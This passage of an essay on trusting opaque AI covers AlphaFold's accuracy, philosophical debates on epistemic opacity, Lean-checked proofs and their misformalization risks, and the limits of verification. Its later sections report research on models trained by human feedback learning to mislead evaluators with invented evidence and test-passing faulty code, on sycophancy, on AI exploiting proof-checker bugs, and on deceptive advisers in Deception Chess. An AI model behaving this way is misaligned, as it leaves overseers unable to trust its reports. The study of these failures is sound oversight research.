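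Researchers have also compared AlphaFold's structures with the results of cross-linking experiments, which chemically link amino acids that are close to each other inside a living cell and then identify the linked pairs. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report a study of human cells in which 92% of the links within single chains fitted AlphaFold's high-confidence structures for proteins that had no measured structure. For measured structures the figure was between 89% and 99%. This is particularly good evidence because people most need predictions for proteins that haven't been measured. But a link shows only that two amino acids are near each other, so this test would miss many of the small errors that Terwilliger and colleagues found.

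Measured structures are not always better than predicted ones. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution instead of in crystals. Researchers compared AlphaFold's predictions for 904 human proteins with published NMR structures. On a measure of fit to the data, the prediction scored significantly better in 30% of cases and the published structure in 2%. A published structure is an interpretation of data, so AlphaFold isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one.

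### Changed proteins and invented structure

These comparisons mostly concern proteins that evolution has produced, so they cannot show whether AlphaFold has learned the physics of folding or only patterns that usually accompany it. A researcher can test this by changing a protein in a way that has a known physical effect and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. If a chemist replaces the amino acids in a pocket so that a drug no longer fits, a model that has learned the physics should stop placing the drug there, while one that has only learned from many similar proteins with drugs in that pocket might still do so.

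AlphaFold 2 has known weaknesses with altered sequences. Replacing five residues with similar ones drastically changes its prediction for some proteins hundreds of residues long, although proteins usually keep their shape after so few mild substitutions. Kovalevskiy and colleagues list the effects of single mutations and the binding of small molecules among the problems AlphaFold had not yet solved. CASP's blind tests support predictions about deliberately altered proteins much less than predictions about natural ones.

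AlphaFold 3 brought a different risk, which its developers warned about: it could invent plausible structure in regions that have none. This is because it builds structures by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, as image generators do. Rathkopf calls such an error *corrosive* if it misleads researchers about something that matters and they have no way of knowing where such errors are likely. A false structure with a low confidence score (pLDDT) is not corrosive, because users can see from the score that it may be wrong. AlphaFold also usually draws regions without structure as long loose strands, which discourages people from reading much into them.

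Rathkopf concludes that AlphaFold keeps corrosive errors under control. That seems right for regions without a fixed shape, which the confidence scores identify well. The conclusion is less convincing for the one in ten high-confidence residues that Terwilliger and colleagues found out of place, because users know roughly how common those errors are but not which residues they affect.

### Koskinen's argument that opaque tools break a chain of trust

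A process has *epistemic opacity* if its users do not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right. The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished two kinds. In the first, the user could learn the steps, as a biologist who never studied optics could learn how a microscope works. In the second, called *essential* opacity, the user could never know all the relevant steps, given the kind of being they are. AlphaFold's developers can read every number in the network, but no one can turn those numbers into reasons that a person can follow.

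Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this conflicts with a widely held account of how science works. The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they cannot check themselves.
2. They can do this responsibly only if they trust those colleagues, in a sense that applies only to people who can be held to account. A colleague who fakes data betrays you, whereas a rope that snaps only disappoints you.
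3. Depending on an instrument is acceptable because some accountable person understands how it works. People who cross a bridge are really trusting its engineers.
4. Some AI tools are essentially opaque, so no such person exists for them.
5. The tools cannot be held to account either.

Scientists who use these tools therefore depend on something the account does not cover. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory explanation of why this reliance is acceptable, but not that the tools are unreliable or that scientists should stop using them. The account in the first two steps goes back to Hardwig, who described physicists depending on colleagues' numbers that they could not have produced themselves.

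*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann 2025) uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need good evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and need trustworthy people to have tested it properly, but that nobody has to understand how it works. This amounts to rejecting the third step. CASP's assessors cannot say how AlphaFold arrived at its predictions, but they can answer for how they scored them, just as an engineer can answer for a bridge.

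Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks people can take responsibility for a tool if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen requires a full understanding of how the tool works inside. But parents are usually liable for damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain they understand far less well than engineers understand any AI. Scientists do not fully know how their own minds reach conclusions either, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for their own work.

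The example of the child shows that someone can be responsible without understanding, but it doesn't show that anyone else has grounds for reliance, since a parent who pays for a broken window has not made the child more predictable. Peters's comparison with scientists' own minds is stronger, because research communities do manage that opacity from outside, through training, peer review and repeated experiments. Peters wants similar checks for AI, including independent audits, and warns that Koskinen's view could excuse developers from responsibility for what they build. After Koskinen replied, Peters maintained in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that full transparency may be an unusually demanding condition for trusting a system's outputs.

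Ortmann's answer fits AlphaFold better because it relies on people other than the developer. DeepMind could monitor and control its program, but it also stood to gain from a good result. Biologists had CASP's scores as well as DeepMind's own claims. But the answer covers only what the assessors tested. Koskinen also points out that instruments have value judgments built into them, such as which kind of error is worse, and that someone should be accountable for these judgments. They matter little when the output is a set of coordinates, but would matter a great deal in a tool that decided which patients to treat first.

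### Reliability without understanding

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already proposed a general answer for computer simulations, called *computational reliabilism*. As Koskinen summarizes it, scientists are justified in relying on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They can do this by verifying and validating it, testing whether its results hold up when conditions change, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge.

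Zakharova objects that this works for ordinary simulations but not for AlphaFold's new predictions. Experts can examine a climate simulation's equations and compare its output with theory. For a protein whose structure nobody has measured, they have no theory or measurement to compare the prediction with. This standard is too strict, since nobody can check a thermometer's every new reading either. People test a thermometer at known temperatures and then rely on it in similar conditions. CASP tested AlphaFold in the same way, and the cross-linking experiments extended the test to proteins without a measured structure.

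It is hard to decide what counts as similar conditions. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone cannot justify relying on a neural network. Networks that do equally well on the same test can behave very differently in use, and because they are opaque, nobody can inspect them to find out which will fail. People know roughly when a thermometer will stop working because they know that mercury expands with heat, but they have no comparable knowledge about a network. The Go program that lost to rings of stones shows that Duede's worry is realistic.

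The evidence for AlphaFold's reliability goes beyond a count of past successes. Its confidence score, pLDDT, varies with the difficulty of each part of a protein, and researchers have compared its predictions with several kinds of measurements. This gives users some warning about where the program will fail, though an unusual protein could still receive a score that is too high.

### Discovering a claim and justifying it

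Duede has also argued that opacity does no harm when scientists use a network's output to decide what to investigate. Philosophers call this the context of discovery, as opposed to the context of justification, in which scientists give the evidence for a claim. For example, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others, found which of these mattered most to its accuracy, and used that hint to formulate a theorem. They then proved the theorem without reference to the network.

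Biologists often treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe research on midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy certain other proteins. AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a particular strand of its target. When the researchers altered or removed that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer attached to them. The evidence that midnolin attaches to its targets by this strand came mainly from the experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend this approach, calling the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

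*AI4Science context distinction* proposes a rule that scientists should use opaque AI for discovery and not for justification. Much current practice breaks this rule. Zakharova notes that most scientists who take a structure from the database do not measure it before using it. A drug company may use the structure to design a thousand candidate molecules and test only the best few in the laboratory. If those fail, the company learns that something was wrong, but not necessarily that it was the structure. Measuring every structure first would remove most of the benefit of having predictions.

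### Zakharova's trilemma

If scientists rely on these structures without measuring them, one may ask whether the structures count as scientific knowledge. Zakharova sets out three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
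3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Most of AlphaFold's structures are untested, and any principle of folding behind them is hidden in the network. So if the second and third claims are true, the first is false.

Zakharova keeps the first two and gives up the third. Scientists treated Neptune and black holes as real before anyone observed them, because a known theory implied them. A guru who had often predicted Nobel-winning discoveries would not have produced scientific knowledge by doing so. To explain how AlphaFold differs from the guru, Zakharova supposes that the network contains a principle of folding. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, she treats scientific knowledge as something that science has collectively. On this view, a principle can be scientific knowledge even if no individual knows it, as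 long as it can be stated as a claim, science has ways of filtering out false results, and other research can build on it.

The weak point in Zakharova's argument is the supposition that AlphaFold has learned how proteins fold. Zakharova acknowledges that it may use shortcuts instead, but leaves that question aside. The possibility should be taken seriously, because AlphaFold's predictions change drastically after some small changes in sequence. It is also odd to say that science knows a principle that nobody can state, use in a calculation or test separately from the network.

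The second claim seems easier to relax, so that a prediction can also count as knowledge if it comes from enough data through a method with good checks on its errors. Zakharova replies that this shows only that AlphaFold's outputs are reliable, which she had assumed from the start. Someone who knows a lottery's odds still doesn't know that a particular ticket will lose, and knowing AlphaFold's success rate may likewise not amount to knowing a particular structure. But a biologist deciding whether to build on a structure mainly needs to know how likely it is to be right, and which parts are likely to be right. The biologist's trust in it can be warranted whether or not it counts as knowledge.

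### What policy advice would need

Biologists trust AlphaFold because it has been right before, and people may soon want to trust an AI system's advice on a carbon tax, or on which line of research to fund, for the same reason. AlphaFold built its record under unusually favourable conditions, because experimenters had spent decades measuring protein structures, each with a fairly definite answer. A government considering a carbon tax can look at only a limited number of earlier ones, in countries that differ in many other ways, and nobody has measured what would have happened in those countries without the tax. For research funding, there is no archive of correct strategies to check the advice against.

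Blind tests could check part of such advice. An adviser could predict the results of experiments that researchers have finished but not published, and assessors could score the predictions as they do in CASP. This would test how well the adviser forecasts results, but not whether it chooses the right experiments, because nobody learns what the rejected ones would have found.

The adviser could also attach a probability to each step of its plan, like the pLDDT, but nobody can check whether those probabilities are accurate without many known outcomes. DeepMind had proteins with known structures on which to train the pLDDT. The parts of a plan also depend on each other more than the domains of a protein do. A biologist can use one domain and ignore how it joins the others, but a tax based on a mistaken forecast of how businesses will react may fail completely.

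Later experiments are the hardest condition to replace. A laboratory can test a predicted structure, find it wrong and lose a few months of work. The effects of a policy may take ten years to appear, and they will be mixed with the effects of recessions and elections. By then the government cannot go back and try the alternative. Trials in a few randomly chosen towns can help with some policies, such as job training, but not with others, such as a change in interest rates.

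People can also agree on what will happen and still disagree about what to do. Two people who accept the same forecast of a carbon tax's effects may weigh jobs against emissions differently, and measurement can't settle which of them is right. An overseer can ask the adviser to separate its forecasts from its recommendation, check the forecasts that can be tested soon, and ask which priorities the recommendation assumes.

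## Proofs checked by machine

Biologists trust a new structure predicted by AlphaFold because most of its earlier predictions were accurate. Mathematicians don't need a track record to trust a proof, because they can check it step by step. But checking takes time and expertise, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they use. A computer program can now check a proof, even one that nobody understands.

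### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code precise enough for a computer to check. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its users share a library of definitions and proved theorems called Mathlib.

The statement 2 + 2 = 4 shows how the checking works. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S, which gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). The proof is then

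2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

Each step applies a definition or one of the two rules, so a program can confirm it by comparing symbols. Longer proofs use more rules and earlier theorems, but a program checks them the same way.

Lean's proof checker is called the *kernel*. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their lecture notes *Lean*, describe it as a small trusted program that checks untrusted proofs. It checks a proof the same way whether a famous mathematician or a language model wrote it. Someone writing a proof can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add an assumption, but Lean can list every assumption that a theorem depends on.

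The kernel can contain a mistake. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof was wrong and exploited a bug, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

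Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an AI do this without being asked. Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory has no contradictions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The developers also made a version in another programming language, because a bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to exist in the other's.

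Lean's older kernel checked the proof that no programming mistake makes con-leche accept false theorems, so the argument is slightly circular. But if con-leche did have such a mistake, the older kernel must also have missed an error in that proof. Both failures together are much less likely than a bug in either program alone.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement, with all its definitions, means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The faulty version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so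 it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody will be able to prove it, so the mistake will probably come to light.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 6 − 20 as 0. Instead of requiring that the primes *p* and *q* add up to *n*, the faulty statement in effect requires only that

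(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this condition for every even *n* from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the statement, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it added up to the right number only for 6.

Someone who knows Lean could spot this error quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. He also discusses a proof written by an AI system from the company Axiom. It proves the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met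 anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the most exotic groups.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is correct is that the system proved it. This is reasonable evidence against one kind of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that accidentally included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

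### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem with a computer's help:

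1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Appel and Haken compiled a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed, largely by hand, that such a map must contain at least one of them.
3. For each arrangement, a computer showed that one could replace the map with a smaller one and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original.
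4. The smaller map needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needed five. So the original needs only four as well, which is a contradiction.

The computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check all of it by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof had to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and confirm it. Anyone who accepts the theorem relies partly on empirical evidence that the computer worked properly, similar to the evidence for a result in physics.

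Tymoczko imagined a genius called Simon among Martian mathematicians. Simon proves many important results, then starts announcing others without a proof that anyone can follow, and his colleagues accept them because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better reasons to think the computer is reliable than to think Simon is, but those reasons aren't mathematical.

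Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what a proof is. That seems right, since Kempe's argument was easy to survey but was never a proof. Tymoczko was still right that people who accept the theorem depend on evidence about a machine, though most mathematicians already depended on evidence about other people when they used theorems whose proofs they had never read.

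The evidence for trusting machine proofs has improved since then. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. His readers need to trust a general checker that other people have used on many other proofs, instead of programs written for that one problem, as Appel and Haken's readers had to.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presenting solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three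 preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with that sign error. Neal McBurnett, who says he understands none of the proofs, downloaded all the Lean code and checked it with his own tools (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Such a check covers only what the code states. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the manuscript came with checked code could easily have assumed that the kernel had confirmed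 it.

The written proof and the formal proof can also differ when both reach the same theorem. OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have solutions that become infinite in a finite time. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of this result does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The theorem is then true, but the check is no evidence that the written argument works. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) expresses little doubt that the result is correct, but calls the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

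The largest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

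The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, because it was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported list of the proof's steps, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

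People then started trying to understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and wrote a guide with the help of AI models. By its second version, the guide had 265 pages (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but it still rested on 13 hypotheses, none of which it fully proved. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. Alpöge described the release as, in effect, just a step, and said he intended to understand the argument, simplify it and write it up properly.

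On 2 December Anthropic released a much shorter result, which took five pages according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). It settles the invariant subspace problem. Rotating three-dimensional space around an axis moves most points but maps the axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like those of ordinary space, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation of the same general kind as a rotation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must have an invariant subspace. The subspace must contain all its limit points and cannot be just the point 0 or the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

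Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument for the counterexample, and Lean checked a formal version. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check. The auditors confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. They then rebuilt the proof and checked it with three kernels. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

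Per Enflo, who had constructed one of those earlier counterexamples, posted a preprint in 2023 arguing that no counterexample exists in Hilbert spaces. A novice going by track records would have had good reason to believe him. The checked proof shows he was wrong, without any need to compare his reputation with Claude's.

### What a certificate leaves out

McBurnett reports that after the Riemann proof, Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This may not matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem. But mathematicians also use proofs to find more general theorems and to see which methods might work elsewhere, and a kernel's check doesn't help with either.

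Avigad and colleagues, seven mathematicians who work on formal proofs, worry about a rush to produce code that nobody will use. They describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions while another team was already working on them. That team tried to tidy up the AI's code, then decided it would be easier to start from scratch, still with help from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that his profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining and refining proofs.

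### Whether checking is easier than producing

If someone claims that three numbers on a list add up to zero and points to them, anyone can check the claim by adding them. Finding the three numbers may take far longer. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, generalizes this example. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that their solutions are much easier to check than to find.

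Formal proofs are easier to check than to find. If a proof has 50 steps with ten options at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, but checking one sequence takes only 50 steps. Under the PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s, an author can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols. A supposed proof of a false statement fails each test at least half the time, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 tests. A reader's comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that Lean has made this theorem unnecessary for checking proofs. Full checks are fast enough for most purposes. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

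In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that people draw too broad a lesson from such problems. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

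An overseer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop, rather than trying to judge every program. The overseer will then reject some good programs whose programmers cannot supply a proof. Lean's users accept the same limitation, since its kernel rejects a true theorem if the proof has a gap.

The reply works only if the overseer can state exactly what the answer has to achieve. "This program stops" is easy to state formally, but "this plan will make AI systems safe" is not. Even in mathematics, checking that a formal statement matches the intended one can be difficult. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than determining whether programs stop. Their result rules out a program that could resolve the ambiguities in every text, but it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one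 short theorem.

Wentworth worries more about open-ended work whose flaws nobody notices. In other posts from 2022, he used portable air conditioners as an example. A unit with one hose cools the air in front of it but also blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside. Buyers feel the cold air and may leave good reviews without noticing the warm air coming in. The problem is easy to test for, but a buyer who doesn't know about it has no reason to do so.

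Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took the opposite view in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Reviewers find many flaws they could not have avoided in their own work, and even imperfect checking can be valuable. If a design has 1,000 parts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that the whole design has no serious flaw is about 37%. If reviewers find and fix nine out of ten flaws, that chance rises to about 90%.

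But this calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If reviewers don't know to look for half of the flaws, even perfect checking for the other half raises the chance only to about 61%. The reviewers can't tell from their results which situation they are in, because they never see the flaws they miss. Once someone finds a flaw, it may take only a minute to demonstrate, just as it is quick to check that three given numbers add up to zero. Showing that no flaws remain requires searching everywhere or a proof, and nobody knows how to write that proof for a research plan with no clear test.

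## When advice is selected to convince the judge

An overseer who has neither a proof nor a clear test for a research plan has to rely on cues, such as whether the argument for it is convincing. This works reasonably well if good plans tend to come with more convincing arguments than bad ones, but much less well if someone picked the argument because it convinces people.

### Twenty drafts

Suppose half of an adviser's answers are right, and 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones look convincing to the judge. Then 60 of every 70 convincing answers are right, or about 86%.

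Now let the adviser write 20 independent versions of the case for each answer and show the judge a convincing one if any exists. If a single version looks convincing with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* versions does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Versions written | Right answers that look convincing | Wrong answers that look convincing | Chance that a convincing answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
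| 1 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | over 99% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 53% |

With three versions, discernment rises from 50 percentage points to about 66, because the adviser gets another chance to explain many right answers that it first explained badly. With 20 versions, discernment falls to 12 points, and a convincing answer is hardly more likely to be right than any other, although the judge reads each argument as well as before.

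The damage comes from rewriting the argument for the same answer. If the adviser instead drafted 20 different answers, half of them right, and showed the judge a convincing one at random, that answer would still be right 86% of the time. But on a hard question, where only one draft in 20 might be right, a convincing draft would be right only 24% of the time.

A judge who knew how many versions the adviser had thrown away could allow for the selection, but judges normally see only the version the adviser kept. Selection does much less harm when the test is reliable. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, it doesn't matter how many wrong proofs an adviser tries. If it accepts one wrong proof in a million, an adviser who submits a million different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. An error rate that is negligible when checking the work of human mathematicians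 may therefore be too high for an AI system that can make millions of attempts.

### Training on human approval

Developers select for convincing answers whenever they train a model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they think is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether it is accuracy or a confident tone, and this can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone.

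Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects the people who judge the answers. In one task, a small language model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could write and run their own tests.

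The researchers trained the question-answering model to get high scores from a scorer, once using a scorer based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once using one based on people's general preferences among chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model when each program it wrote passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

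| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer for similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general scorer | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

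Before training, evaluators could often tell when the question-answering model was wrong because it invented irrelevant evidence or defended one option and then switched to the other. After training, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which were often too simple to reveal the fault. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

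Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore mainly that training had rewarded approval.

The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had little time. The reward for programs was also a proxy for human judgment, though it predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the model, and a more capable model could probably find arguments that would still convince evaluators who had more than three minutes to check them.

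### Flattery and overstatement

Agreeing with the judge is an easy way to win approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues on comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users so much that it had become unreliable.

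Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which a bias in people's preferences turns into a change in the model's behaviour. A simplified version of the standard theory of RLHF shows how a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose that people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one in a share *p* of comparisons. Training then changes the odds that the model flatters:

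new odds = old odds × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(1/β),

where β measures how firmly the developers hold the model to its original behaviour. If people prefer flattery only 55% of the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that used to flatter people in 10% of its answers would then do so in 45%.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people who compare answers mark down admissions of uncertainty. If so, confidence may increase in the same way, but the paper offers an argument about incentives, not a measurement.

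Sycophancy also undermines the natural test of challenging an adviser's answer to see whether the adviser stands by it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn to treat a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong. An overseer who sees a model back down can't tell whether it has found an error or given in. Jones and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 also showed that less flattery doesn't guarantee more honesty.

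### Two games of Deception Chess

An adviser can also mislead a judge on purpose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this with chess programs that advise a player, some built to help the player win and others to make the player lose. The player would know how common each kind was, but not which kind was giving the advice. A dishonest program would have to recommend moves that look good until the opponent replies, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously bad. An honest program would also have trouble convincing the player, because the best move sometimes looks strange and a dishonest program can copy anything an honest one says in its own defence.

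In 2023, volunteers on an internet forum tried a version with human advisers, which they called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a chess program and got advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted the player to win, and the other two wanted the player to lose.

In the first game, the organiser was the honest adviser. The organiser roughly estimated the player's rating at 800 to 900, the program's at 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should average about 0.09 points per game, but this player won.

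The player won without working out whom to trust. One of the dishonest advisers confessed near the end, and the player then thought there was a 70% chance that the other dishonest adviser was honest. Earlier, the honest adviser had mistakenly recommended a queen move. A dishonest adviser called it a plot, and the player rightly avoided the move. When the honest adviser later suggested a move that would have simplified to a winning endgame, the player rejected it because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice.

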